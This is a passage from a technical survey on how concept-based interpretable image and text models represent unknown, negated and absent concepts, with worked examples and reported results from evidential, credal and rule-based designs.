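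At $p = 0.5$, where MixCEM is most uncertain, it removes even this possible difference by dropping the image-specific part, so every photograph gets the same midpoint between the two fixed vectors. For a rare concept, the entropy is low even when the model can't tell whether the concept is present. At a base rate of 5%, $H$ is only 0.29, so the cushions keep 71% of their image-specific part, as if the model were fairly sure that they were indoors.

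The spread of ProbCBM's concept distributions is the best candidate for separating an unknown concept from a negated one. It is less likely to separate missing from conflicting evidence, because training shapes the spread only through yes-or-no concept labels and a penalty that keeps the distributions from collapsing to points. A concept's label is hard to predict whether the photograph lacks evidence or contains conflicting evidence, so either can increase the spread.

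Better labels alone would not remove the limitation. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) trains CEMs on labels that are probabilities instead of zeros and ones. These labels record an annotator's doubt, but only as a value between present and absent. De Santis and colleagues used CEBaB, whose annotators could answer "can't tell", but turned its aspects into yes-or-no concepts such as "good food". A model with such concepts has no separate vector for a review that never mentions the food. It would need a third quantity to represent missing evidence, which evidential CEMs provide.

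## Adding a separate value for unknown

The mixing weights in a concept embedding model always add up to 1, so they show whether the evidence favors presence or absence, but not how much evidence there is. Several newer designs add a separate value for how much is unknown. Most of them show this value to the user but don't pass it to the label predictor, which still receives a single blend of the presence and absence embeddings. The usual training losses also don't guarantee that the value is high when information is missing.

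### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The simplest scheme comes from subjective logic, which Jøsang described in a 2016 book. Suppose there are $r$ units of evidence for a concept and $s$ units against it. Then

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2},$$

where $b$ is belief, $d$ is disbelief and $u$ is uncertainty. The three always add up to 1. With no evidence the uncertainty is 1, and the first two units of evidence halve it. A user who needs a single probability can divide up the uncertainty according to the base rate $a$:

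$$p = b + a\,u.$$

The table applies these formulas to the four photographs from earlier sections, with invented amounts of evidence and a base rate of 0.5.

| Photograph | Evidence for / against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunroom | 1 / 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cushions | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Covered terrace | 9 / 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
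| Walled room | 0 / 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The cushions and the terrace have the same probability, but the cushions have an uncertainty of 1 and the terrace has an uncertainty of 0.1. Weak evidence, negation, missing evidence and conflicting evidence each have their own pattern of belief and disbelief. The scheme also works for rare concepts. If only 5% of the photographs were outdoors, the cushions would get a probability of 0.05, the same as the walled room's in the table, but their uncertainty would still be 1.

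In these formulas, each unit of evidence is one similar case. Someone who has seen $r$ similar photographs with the concept and $s$ without it can represent their estimate by a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a proportion that narrows as $r+s$ grows. Nine similar cases on each side therefore raise the terrace's probability from a base rate of 5% to 45.5%, whereas under Bayes' rule, clues whose likelihood ratios cancel out leave it at 5%. A neural network doesn't keep a tally of similar cases and has to learn to output $r$ and $s$, so their meaning depends on the training loss.

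### Evidence for and against in skin disease

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, built these quantities into a CEM that diagnoses skin disease. Two linear layers take each concept's presence and absence vectors and output the evidence for the concept, $r$, and against it, $s$. ReLUs keep both amounts nonnegative. The parameters of a Beta distribution are then $\alpha = r+1$ and $\beta = s+1$, and the uncertainty is $u = 2/(\alpha+\beta)$.

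For a concept label $c$ of 1 or 0, the loss is

$$\psi(\alpha+\beta) + c\Big[\ln\beta + \tfrac{1-\beta}{\beta} - \psi(\alpha)\Big] + (1-c)\Big[\ln\alpha + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \psi(\beta)\Big].$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. When the label is 1, $\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\alpha)$ shrinks as evidence for the concept grows, and $\ln\beta + (1-\beta)/\beta$ penalizes evidence against it. When the label is 0, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ swap roles. Gao and colleagues sum this loss over the concepts and add it to the ordinary loss for the diagnosis.

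Gao and colleagues tested the model on photographs of malignant growths, benign growths and other skin conditions. Dermatologists had labelled concepts in 3,218 of the photographs, and the researchers used the 22 concepts that appeared in at least 50 of them. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model | Concept AUC | Concept F1 | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 69.15 | 54.46 | 76.37 |
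| CEM | 71.00 | 54.95 | 78.63 |
| ProbCBM | 74.60 | 57.01 | 73.00 |
| Evidential CEM | 80.45 | 64.99 | 77.33 |

The evidential model predicted concepts much better than the others and diagnosed about as well as the CBM and the CEM. But these scores depend only on the predicted concepts and diagnoses, so they don't show whether $u$ is high when a concept is hard to see.

Gao and colleagues used $u$ to find concepts that a vision-language model had labelled badly. They trained the concept layer on automatic labels for the 13,305 pictures that lacked expert ones, and flagged concepts with an uncertainty of at least 0.6. For each flagged concept, they collected 50 positive and 50 negative examples and fitted a dividing line between them. If a picture fell on the negative side, they changed its automatic label for that concept to 0; otherwise they kept the label. This raised the concept AUC from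 72.94% to 78.55%.

The correction can lower a label but never raise it, and it has no separate value for "unknown". A doubtful automatic label therefore either stays the same or becomes an ordinary "absent". The flag is also likely to miss concepts that the vision-language model labels confidently but wrongly, since consistent labels lead to low uncertainty.

The other use was to choose which concept an expert should correct next. Correcting the most uncertain concept first improved the diagnosis faster than correcting concepts in random order. Gao and colleagues did not compare this with the simpler policy of choosing the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, so the result doesn't show that $u$ provides any information beyond the probability.

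The label predictor receives the usual CEM mixture, with weights $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ for presence and $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ for absence, but never $u$ itself. The weight for presence equals $b+0.5u$, and this fixes the base rate at 0.5 for every concept, however rare. The cushions and the terrace would both get a weight of one half, even though the user would see very different uncertainties for them.

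### Letting concepts inform one another

A successor, *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* (Qiu, Yue and colleagues, ICML 2026), drops the assumption that concepts are independent. It keeps a Beta distribution for each concept and joins the distributions with a Gaussian copula, which links quantities without changing each one's own distribution. The model draws correlated random numbers from a normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the matching concept's Beta distribution. If birds with grey breasts tend to be grey all over, a high value for one of these concepts then usually comes with a high value for the other.

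This helps most when concept labels are scarce. When Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of labelled concepts on CUB, their model's lead over a competitor, AR-CBM, grew from about 3% to 57%. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, the lead grew from under 3% to about 32%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes a CEM with dependent concepts. Correcting one concept updates the probabilities and vectors of the others, but this CEM has no separate value for missing evidence.

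Modelling dependence between concepts carries a risk when a part is hidden. The Black Tern's other features may make black wings very probable even though no wing is in view. That inference is reasonable, but the user should be able to see that it is an inference. Keeping each concept's own distribution separate from the correlations makes this possible in principle. Qiu and colleagues train the label predictor on concept values drawn from the joint distribution, so uncertainty reaches the predictor as variation between draws, and it has no separate uncertainty input that it could weight.

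### What the training loss does to uncertainty

The main objection to all evidential models is that $u$ may reflect the loss function more than the evidence. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced the method, added a penalty that pulls the output towards an "I do not know" state unless evidence improves the fit. In its example, a network learns to treat a circular pattern as evidence for one digit and then sees the same pattern in a six. Training should then reduce the evidence that the pattern produces. Conflicting examples can therefore lower the total evidence, as if the input had contained less information.

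Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out which distribution several popular evidential losses favour when the network is flexible and the data unlimited. Suppose a concept is present in a share $\theta$ of the photographs that look alike to the network. For a yes-or-no concept, with a uniform prior and no extra training on unfamiliar inputs, their result simplifies to

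$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(1+\nu\theta,\; 1+\nu(1-\theta)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is a constant set by the weight of the penalty. The total evidence is $\nu\theta + \nu(1-\theta) = \nu$ for every photograph. With $\nu = 10$, the uncertainty is 2/12, or about 0.17, for the cushions, the terrace and the walled room alike, and more data would not change it. Qiu and colleagues' concept terms have this form. If each has a weight of 1 and the label loss has no influence, $\nu$ is 1 and every concept in every photograph gets an uncertainty of 2/3.

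Gao and colleagues' loss penalises only evidence against the recorded label, so its best value of $u$ does vary, but it varies with $\theta$, which is the same kind of quantity as the concept probability. If half of a group of look-alike photographs are outdoors, minimising the concept loss gives $\alpha=\beta\approx1.33$ and an uncertainty of 0.75. These values are the same whether the photographs contain no clues or many conflicting ones.

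The result is worse for a rare concept. At a base rate of 5%, the best output for the cushions is almost exactly $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10.2$, which means a disbelief of 0.82 and an uncertainty of 0.18. The output would therefore show an unknown concept as largely negated. The sunroom, where the probability is 9.5%, would get an uncertainty of 0.31, so the photograph with some evidence would look less certain than the one with none. Some of the skin concepts may be even rarer, since 50 out of 3,218 pictures is 1.6%.

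A real network is trained on limited data and may stop well short of this optimum, so $u$ can still carry useful information. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it is not, but points out that many applications need only relative uncertainty. Relative uncertainty is enough for choosing which concept to check first, but an explanation that prints "unknown" whenever $u$ exceeds 0.6 needs the value itself to be meaningful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) similarly treats evidential learning as a heuristic, and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to a point.

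High uncertainty can also be a sign of failed training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports an evidential network with ReLU outputs that was trained on only four examples and assigned zero evidence to two of them. A ReLU passes back no training signal when its input is negative, so the network stopped learning from those two examples. Evidential CEM uses ReLUs in the same place, so an uncertainty of 1 may mean only that the evidence outputs stopped learning from an image, although the label loss can still change the concept vectors and allow learning to resume. Builders can check for this problem by looking for training images that have clear concept labels but no evidence for or against the concept.

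### Intervals, and a separate output for ambiguity

If a network doesn't learn from the usual losses which inputs lack information, its builder can supply labels that mark those inputs. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* presents CREDENCE, a CBM for text that measures the model's own uncertainty separately from ambiguity in the input.

To measure ignorance, CREDENCE runs five concept predictors, or heads, on the output of the same frozen language model. The heads differ in size and in how much random noise they receive in training. If their probabilities for "good food" range from 0.55 to 0.80, CREDENCE outputs the interval [0.55, 0.80], known as a credal prediction. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance between the heads. To measure ambiguity, it trains a separate output on the disagreement between human annotators.

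The experiments used the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, whose annotators could answer "can't tell". The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Method | Epistemic uncertainty and errors | Ambiguity and the share of "can't tell" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.142 | 0.287 |
| CBM with an ensemble | 0.189 | 0.356 |
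| CREDENCE without the ambiguity output | 0.285 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE | 0.287 | 0.785 |

The ambiguity output accounts for the whole gain in the last column, and the evidential method is among the weakest in that column. The output correlated more strongly with the annotators on concepts they marked as unknown more often. The correlation was 0.72 for food, where 25% of the answers were "can't tell", and 0.83 for noise, where about 75% were. "Been there many times", which mentions no aspect of the restaurant, got an ambiguity of 0.98, while "The service was fantastic and the food was very good" got 0.25.

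The correlation with errors is much weaker, and it depends on the heads being different. It fell to 0.212 when all the heads were the same size. Agreement between the heads is therefore only modest evidence that a concept prediction is right. They share a frozen encoder, so they can all make the same mistake.

Reviews with high ambiguity but little disagreement between heads had the highest accuracy, 85.7%, compared with 78.8% when both measures were low, so high ambiguity was not a reason to distrust the final label either. Correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised it by 6.4. This difference is hard to interpret because the dataset has only four concepts, so either ranking should have selected all of them.

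CREDENCE's label predictor is a linear layer that receives the heads' mean probability for each concept, but neither uncertainty value. CREDENCE can separately use the intervals to calculate the lowest and highest possible score for each label. If "good food" has a weight of 2, the interval above contributes between 1.1 and 1.6 to the score. A user can see from these bounds whether disagreement between the heads could change the label. However, the bounds ignore the ambiguity output, and an unmentioned concept gets a narrow interval if all five heads agree on it.

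### Keeping the two uncertainties apart

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues study the same problem in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, first posted in February 2026, two months before CREDENCE. Instead of the ensemble, they use one output for epistemic uncertainty and one for aleatoric, each with its own parameters and training target. The encoder is frozen and the two outputs use different projections of its features, so neither output's training signal can change the other's parameters.

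On CEBaB, the correlation between the two uncertainties was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. This was partly due to an explicit penalty on correlation, but without the penalty the correlation was still only 0.12 to 0.23. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that separate parameters don't guarantee that the outputs mean what their names suggest, and both training targets give reason to doubt that they do.

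The epistemic output learns to predict the gap between the concept's probability and its yes-or-no label. If the evidence leaves the probability at 0.5, that gap is 0.5 whichever label is correct, and more data can't reduce it. The epistemic output can therefore be high for an ambiguous concept, even though it is supposed to measure uncertainty that more data can reduce.

The aleatoric output learns the entropy of the annotators' answers. In the paper's example, three annotators answer "positive" and two "unknown", which gives an entropy of 0.67. But if all five answer "unknown", the entropy is zero, the same as if all five had answered "positive". A review that never mentions the noise may therefore be labeled completely unambiguous because every annotator answered "unknown". Builders who want to detect missing information should train on the share of "unknown" answers and keep disagreement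 as a separate value.

The label predictor receives only the central concept prediction, not the two uncertainties. But the paper allows concepts to have three classes, "negative", "unknown" and "positive". The central prediction then includes a score for "unknown", which the label predictor can use. Adding this class is simpler than using a credal set and answers the user's question more directly.

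### Coding "not asked" in the label predictor's input

Another family of models gives the label predictor an explicit code for concepts whose values it doesn't have. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats classification as a series of questions, such as "is the back blue?". Based on the answers so far, one network chooses the next question and another predicts the label. The process stops when the prediction is confident or stable enough.

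For birds and news articles, the input is +1 for a concept that is present, −1 for one that is absent and 0 for a question that hasn't been asked. During training, the program hides the answers to all but a random number of questions, so the label predictor learns how to handle a 0. In the Black Tern case, a zero for black wings had always meant "not black" in training. The question-asking model identified 75.2% of CUB's birds after an average of 19 questions, compared with 76.3% when it had the answers to all 312.

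For this bird model, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the majority vote for each species as training labels. A separate network answers every question with +1 (yes) or −1 (no), even if the question is about hidden wings, so 0 never means "not visible".

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' models for two small medical datasets do distinguish these states, coding "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "can't say" as −1. A separate mask records which questions have been asked. In the bird model, 0 means "not asked" instead, so anyone reusing the data has to check the coding. The medical codes would also mislead a linear label predictor, because they place "no" halfway between "yes" and "can't say". The medical models use a deeper network, which can learn to treat the three values separately.

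*IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to written chest X-ray reports. A language model answers up to 200 of 520 possible questions about each report with +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for "unknown", and the label predictor uses these answers. For instance, if a report doesn't mention the heart, the question of whether its size is normal gets a 0. The system outperformed a CBM on all six diagnostic tasks. For an enlarged heart, its average precision was 0.892, against 0.791 for the CBM. But its label predictor had five layers and the CBM's was linear, so we can't tell how much the "unknown" answers contributed.

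Ge and colleagues store the answers in a vector and mask the questions that weren't asked. If masked entries are also set to 0, as in the bird model, the label predictor can't distinguish a question that the report doesn't answer from one that nobody asked. That would discard useful evidence, because a fracture is less likely when the radiologist doesn't mention one.

### Why a linear label predictor needs two numbers

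The choice of code matters even more in a CBM, because its label predictor is usually linear. Suppose 90% of living rooms and 30% of patios have a couch. Seeing a couch multiplies the odds of a living room against a patio by 3, which adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the log-odds. Knowing that there is no couch multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.7$, which adds −1.95 to the log-odds. If we don't know whether there is a couch, the concept should add 0.

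With the codes +1, −1 and 0, the predictor has one weight and an offset. To produce 1.10 for +1 and −1.95 for −1, the weight must be 1.52 and the offset −0.42. An unknown couch then contributes −0.42 instead of 0, which reduces the odds that a photograph with no information about couches shows a living room by about a third.

A value and a mask solve this. The mask $m$ is 1 if the concept's state is known and 0 if not, and the value $v$ is 1 only if the concept is present. The contribution is $w_v v + w_m m$:

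| State | Value, mask | Contribution with $w_v=3.04$ and $w_m=-1.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1, 1 | 1.10 |
| Absent | 0, 1 | −1.95 |
| Unknown | 0, 0 | 0 |

(The first row differs from 3.04 − 1.95 only because of rounding.) This mask is part of the model's input, unlike the earlier mask, which is part of the training loss. A third number could distinguish "not visible" from "not asked" if the difference matters for the label.

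An evidential CEM could pass on its uncertainty in much the same way. Instead of weights that add up to 1, it could use belief $b$ and disbelief $d$ and send $b\,c^+ + d\,c^-$ to the label predictor. With the earlier vectors, $(3,1)$ for present and $(1,2)$ for absent, the label predictor would receive $(0,0)$ for the cushions, $(1.80,1.35)$ for the terrace and $(0.90,1.80)$ for the walled room. It currently receives $(2,1.5)$ for both the cushions and the terrace. The change would help only if training also gave $b$ and $d$ their intended meaning, for example with labels for hidden parts.

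A label predictor that receives "unknown" as an input may not treat it as neutral. Ducks photographed on water seldom show their legs, so the predictor may learn to count hidden legs as evidence for a duck. This could improve accuracy on similar photographs, but a user who marked the legs as unknown would then push the prediction towards "duck". Hiding the values of visible concepts at random during training, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues do, weakens the association, because birds of every species then appear with unknown legs.

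## Explaining a prediction by what is absent

An explanation of a prediction may omit a concept even when the label predictor relies heavily on that concept's absence. For a linear predictor, the usual explanation lists each concept's contribution to the score, which is its weight multiplied by its activation. An absent concept has an activation of 0, so its contribution is also 0 and it does not appear in the list.

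### One function, three explanations

Suppose a model computes its score for "living room" as

$$0.5 + 2\cdot\text{couch} - 3\cdot\text{outdoors},$$

where 1 means present and 0 means absent. A photograph of a walled room with a couch scores 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. The explanation would list "couch: +2" and leave out "outdoors", although the score would drop to −0.5 if the concept were present.

If the same model uses −1 for absent and +1 for present, its function becomes 1·couch − 1.5·outdoors, with no offset, and every photograph keeps its score. The walled room still scores 2.5, but the absence of "outdoors" now contributes +1.5, more than the couch does.

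Both explanations follow one formula. If concept $j$ has weight $w_j$ on the 0-to-1 scale and activation $c_j$, its contribution is

$$w_j\,(c_j - r_j),$$

where $r_j$ is a reference value, and the offset absorbs the rest. The table adds a third choice, the concept's base rate, taken here as 0.7 for "couch" and 0.4 for "outdoors".

| Reference value | Offset | Couch | Outdoors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
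| 0 (absent coded as 0) | 0.5 | +2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (absent coded as −1) | 0 | +1 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Base rate | 0.7 | +0.6 | +1.2 | 2.5 |

All of these rows are correct, but each compares the photograph with something different. The first compares it with a picture that has no concepts, the second with a picture in which every concept is half present, and the third with the average picture in the dataset. The second comparison is hard to interpret unless the base rates are 50%.

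The base rate is usually the best reference value for an explanation, because it keeps the contributions of unremarkable absences small. If 1% of photographs show a parrot, the absence of a parrot contributes only a hundredth of the concept's weight. With a reference value of 0.5, it would contribute half the weight, and the explanations of a model with hundreds of mostly absent concepts would consist largely of absences.

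When the model stores an unknown concept as 0, it treats the concept as absent. For the close-up of the cushions, the last row of the table would still show a contribution of +1.2 from "not outdoors", which nobody has observed. Entering the base rate of 0.4 instead reduces the contribution to 0 and the score to 1.3. But if the explanation uses a reference value of 0, the 0.4 contributes −1.2, and the missing information looks like evidence against a living room. The value for "unknown" therefore has to match the reference value.

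The "NOT" labels in Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM also depend on a reference value. Both models subtract each concept's average score over the training images, so "NOT" means only that the score is below average. If the same rule were applied to probabilities in a dataset where 90% of the photographs show a person, a photograph with a 0.8 probability of showing a person would fall below the average and be labelled "NOT person", even though it probably shows one.

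### Living room rather than patio

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) summarises the view from philosophy and cognitive science that people usually ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is an alternative they expected or considered. They seldom want a complete account of why a model chose a label. To explain why a vessel is a teapot rather than a vase, for example, mentioning the spout may be enough.

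For a linear label predictor, a contrastive explanation is a subtraction. Suppose the score for "patio" is 2·couch + 2·outdoors. Subtracting it from the score for "living room" gives

$$0.5 + 0\cdot\text{couch} - 5\cdot\text{outdoors}.$$

The couch has the same weight for both labels, so it cancels out. In the walled room, "living room" wins by 0.5. With a reference of 0, neither concept contributes to that lead, so the explanation is empty. With the base rate of 0.4 as the reference, "not outdoors" contributes +2 against an offset of −1.5, which is the explanation a person would expect.

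A contrastive question also limits which absences are worth mentioning. A living room lacks a steering wheel, a parrot and countless other things, but only the absent concepts that would favour the foil matter. The 2025 paper on teapots and vases applies this idea to an ordinary image classifier. For each picture of a teapot, its method finds the most similar picture of a vase, compares the units relevant to the two classifications, and removes those the pictures share. The explanation then lists what the teapot picture contains as present and what only the vase picture contains as absent.

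These lists can be long. The median explanation had about 17 concepts when the method used only the units that made up the top quarter of the relevance, and about 100 when it used those that made up the bottom quarter. Each "concept" is a unit inside the network that a person or program may still have to name, so a missing unit does not by itself verify that a concept is absent.

### Pertinent negatives

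Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for an absence that matters to a diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Sputum and chills are therefore pertinent negatives, which the paper defines as features whose absence is necessary for the classification. A pertinent positive is a feature in a minimal set whose presence is sufficient for the classification.

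A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports the label the model chose. It differs from a feature that is present and counts against that label, such as a floor lamp in a photograph of a patio that the model still labels "patio". Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why a model chose a label mainly wants the supporting evidence, which includes such absences.

Their method finds pertinent negatives by adding things to the input until the label changes. Let $x_0$ be the original input, $t$ its predicted label, $s_i$ the score for label $i$, and $\delta$ the addition. The method minimises

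$$c\,\max\Big\{s_t(x_0+\delta)-\max_{i\ne t}s_i(x_0+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term falls as another label overtakes $t$, and stops falling once that label leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last term uses an autoencoder, $\mathrm{AE}$, which is a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, to penalise additions that make the input look unnatural. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. For a handwritten 3, the method found that a short horizontal stroke at the top would turn it into a 5, so the digit is a 3 partly because that stroke is missing.

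*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would alter the label. Builders can therefore use existing counterfactual methods. The search is especially easy in a CBM because it can change concepts instead of pixels. Setting "outdoors" to 1 in the walled room turns a lead of 0.5 for "living room" into a lead of 4.5 for "patio", so "outdoors" is a pertinent negative.

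The same test gives the same answer for the cushions if the model has stored their unknown "outdoors" as 0. The test measures how the label would change if a concept were added, whether or not the concept is known to be absent. Dhurandhar and colleagues also had to define absence for pixels, and they treated a value of zero, the black background, as absent. That works for clean scans of digits, but a black patch over the top of the 3 would also count as missing ink. Other evidence is therefore needed to establish that the concepts or ink the search identifies as missing are really absent.

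### What "present or not" leaves out

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) formally define such explanations in terms of concepts. They treat each concept as either present in the network's internal representation or absent from it. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label.

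Each concept has a strength, the cosine similarity between the image's representation and the concept's direction, which can be positive, negative or zero. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero, and the explanation records the sign it had before. For example, one contrastive explanation for a correctly classified ship is "bay" with a plus and "countryside" with a minus, and erasing both concepts changes the label.

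Checking every combination of 300 concepts would be impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. Under this assumption, they can test a candidate set with a single run of the network's final part. With one pair of erasure and search methods, they found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations for each correctly classified picture of a car. Because a single image can have so many valid explanations, they count which ones recur across many images.

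Erasing a negative strength removes the evidence against "countryside" without adding any countryside to the picture. In the running example, the equivalent step moves "outdoors" from 0 to its base rate. At a base rate of 0.4, this changes the 0.5 lead for "living room" into a 1.5 lead for "patio". If only 5% of photographs were outdoors, "living room" would keep a lead of 0.25, and the label would change only if "outdoors" were present. An explanation based on erasure could then miss an absence that Dhurandhar and colleagues' method would find.

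The effect of erasing an unknown concept depends on how the model stores it. If the concept has a strength of exactly zero and erasure doesn't change the other concepts, erasing it changes nothing, so minimal contrastive explanations rightly exclude it. But in a CBM where 0 means absent, erasing an absent concept also changes nothing, so contrastive explanations can list only concepts that are present. Canizales and colleagues subtract the average from CLIP's representations first, so the minus sign on "countryside" means roughly "less like countryside than usual", which is weaker than a denial.

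An older definition, which their paper applies to ordinary input features, handles unknown concepts better. It calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. A builder could require every concept in such a set to be known. In the walled room, "not outdoors" alone is then sufficient for "living room" rather than "patio", since the couch makes no difference. For the cushions, the only known concept is the couch, and the lead of "living room" over "patio" is +0.5 if they are indoors and −4.5 if they are outdoors. No set of known concepts guarantees the label, so the model should report that the choice depends on whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors.

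*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal part of the input that can change the decision if altered in the right way. An unknown concept has no established value to alter, so it can't be a reason for the label, but it can help a user decide which question to answer next.

### Rules with negated conditions

Some label predictors use logical rules instead of weighted sums, and these rules can include negated concepts directly. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner and illustrates it with the rule that a fruit is a banana if it is yellow and not round. The rule leaves out softness because bananas can be soft or hard.

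For each label, one small network determines whether a concept appears in the rule as positive or negated, and another determines whether it is relevant. Both take the concept's embedding as input, so the rule can change from one photograph to the next. The model then evaluates the rule on the concept activations alone. A positive concept with activation $c$ has a truth value of $c$, a negated one has $1-c$, and an irrelevant one has 1. The label's truth value is the smallest of these values.

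The rule "couch and not outdoors" can be computed as the minimum of the "couch" value and one minus the "outdoors" value. If "couch" is 0.9 and "outdoors" is 0.05, the result is min(0.9, 0.95) = 0.9. If "outdoors" is unknown and the model enters it as 0.5, the result is min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, these operations match Kleene's three-valued tables, so the rule can handle an unknown concept. But if 5% of pictures are outdoors, a calibrated encoder gives "outdoors" a value of 0.05, not 0.5, for a picture of cushions with no evidence of the setting. The model then applies "not outdoors" with the same confidence as it would for a picture with evidence of a room.

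Marking the concept as irrelevant would not solve this. The rule would become "living room if there is a couch", which implies that the location doesn't matter. An unknown concept differs from an irrelevant one because learning its value might change the prediction.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that stores a fixed set of learned rules, so people can inspect all of them before using it. In each rule, a concept is positive, negated or irrelevant, and a neural network chooses which rule to apply to an input. On CelebA's photographs of faces, the model's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 35.7% for the Deep Concept Reasoner, 49.0% for a linear CBM and 65.4% for a CEM.

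The model's rules for restaurant reviews consist mostly of negations. One rule for a positive review requires that the food and the ambiance are not bad and that the noise is unknown, not bad and not good. Debot and colleagues split each aspect into three yes-or-no concepts (good, bad and unknown), which is a simple way to let a rule check whether information is missing. But "food not bad" remains ambiguous, since it is true whether a review praises the food or never mentions it. A further condition on "food unknown" would separate the two cases.

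A negation in one of these rules need not be a pertinent negative either. One rule for black hair requires that the person doesn't have arched eyebrows or blond hair and that the picture is not blurry. The absence of blond hair plausibly matters, but a blurry photograph can still show black hair. The training objective encourages such conditions because it rewards a rule for matching the concepts of the images it covers, with a factor of 1 for a correct negation and 0.5 for marking the concept irrelevant. If nearly all the images a rule covers are sharp, the objective favors including "not blurry" because it is typical of those images.

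The network's choice of rule can also decide a prediction without using the concepts. The rulebook for reviews contains a rule for "positive" with no conditions, which is always true, and another that requires the food to be good, bad and unknown at once, which no correctly labelled review can satisfy. The network can accept the label by choosing the first rule or reject it by choosing the second. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that their model explains only positive predictions and leave negative reasoning for future work.

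Later systems extend both designs. *CLMN* (2025) applies polarity and relevance networks to text, but reports that a classifier using only the resulting rules would perform badly because it ignores the text's other features. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) learns rules that predict some concepts from others, so a model of this kind might infer "not outdoors" from a ceiling.

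Experts can also write the rules. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) does this for bees with a system called FLUENT. A green metallic sweat bee, for instance, has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT can't highlight missing hair in a photograph, so it finds a similar picture of a bee that has the hair and highlights it there.

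FLUENT also takes the reliability of its concept detectors into account. It gives each rule $r$ the score

$$P(\hat\ell\mid \ell_r)\sum_{c\,\text{satisfying}\,r}\;\prod_i P(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\,P(c_i),$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the label predicted by a separate classifier, $\ell_r$ the label that the rule belongs to, $\hat c_i$ the detector's yes-or-no output and $c_i$ the true state of the concept. The product covers only the concepts in the rule. A detector that often misses dense leg hair therefore provides little support for a rule that requires its absence over one that requires its presence.

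These error rates are averages, however, so the same rates apply to a picture in which the hind legs are out of view as to one that shows them clearly. Mirhaji and colleagues note that features may be hidden in field photographs. Across 12 networks, the label implied by the chosen rule was 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier's own label. The concept labels in this test were also the same for every bee in a class, so agreement with the expected rule doesn't establish that the detectors detected the features.

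### The case for explaining by presence alone

Many designs give only positive reasons for a prediction. ProtoPNet, a prototype network, explains a prediction by pointing to parts of the image that resemble typical parts of the class. However, Mirhaji and colleagues point out that two later prototype networks, ProtoTree and ProtoArgNet, can also use evidence against a prediction.

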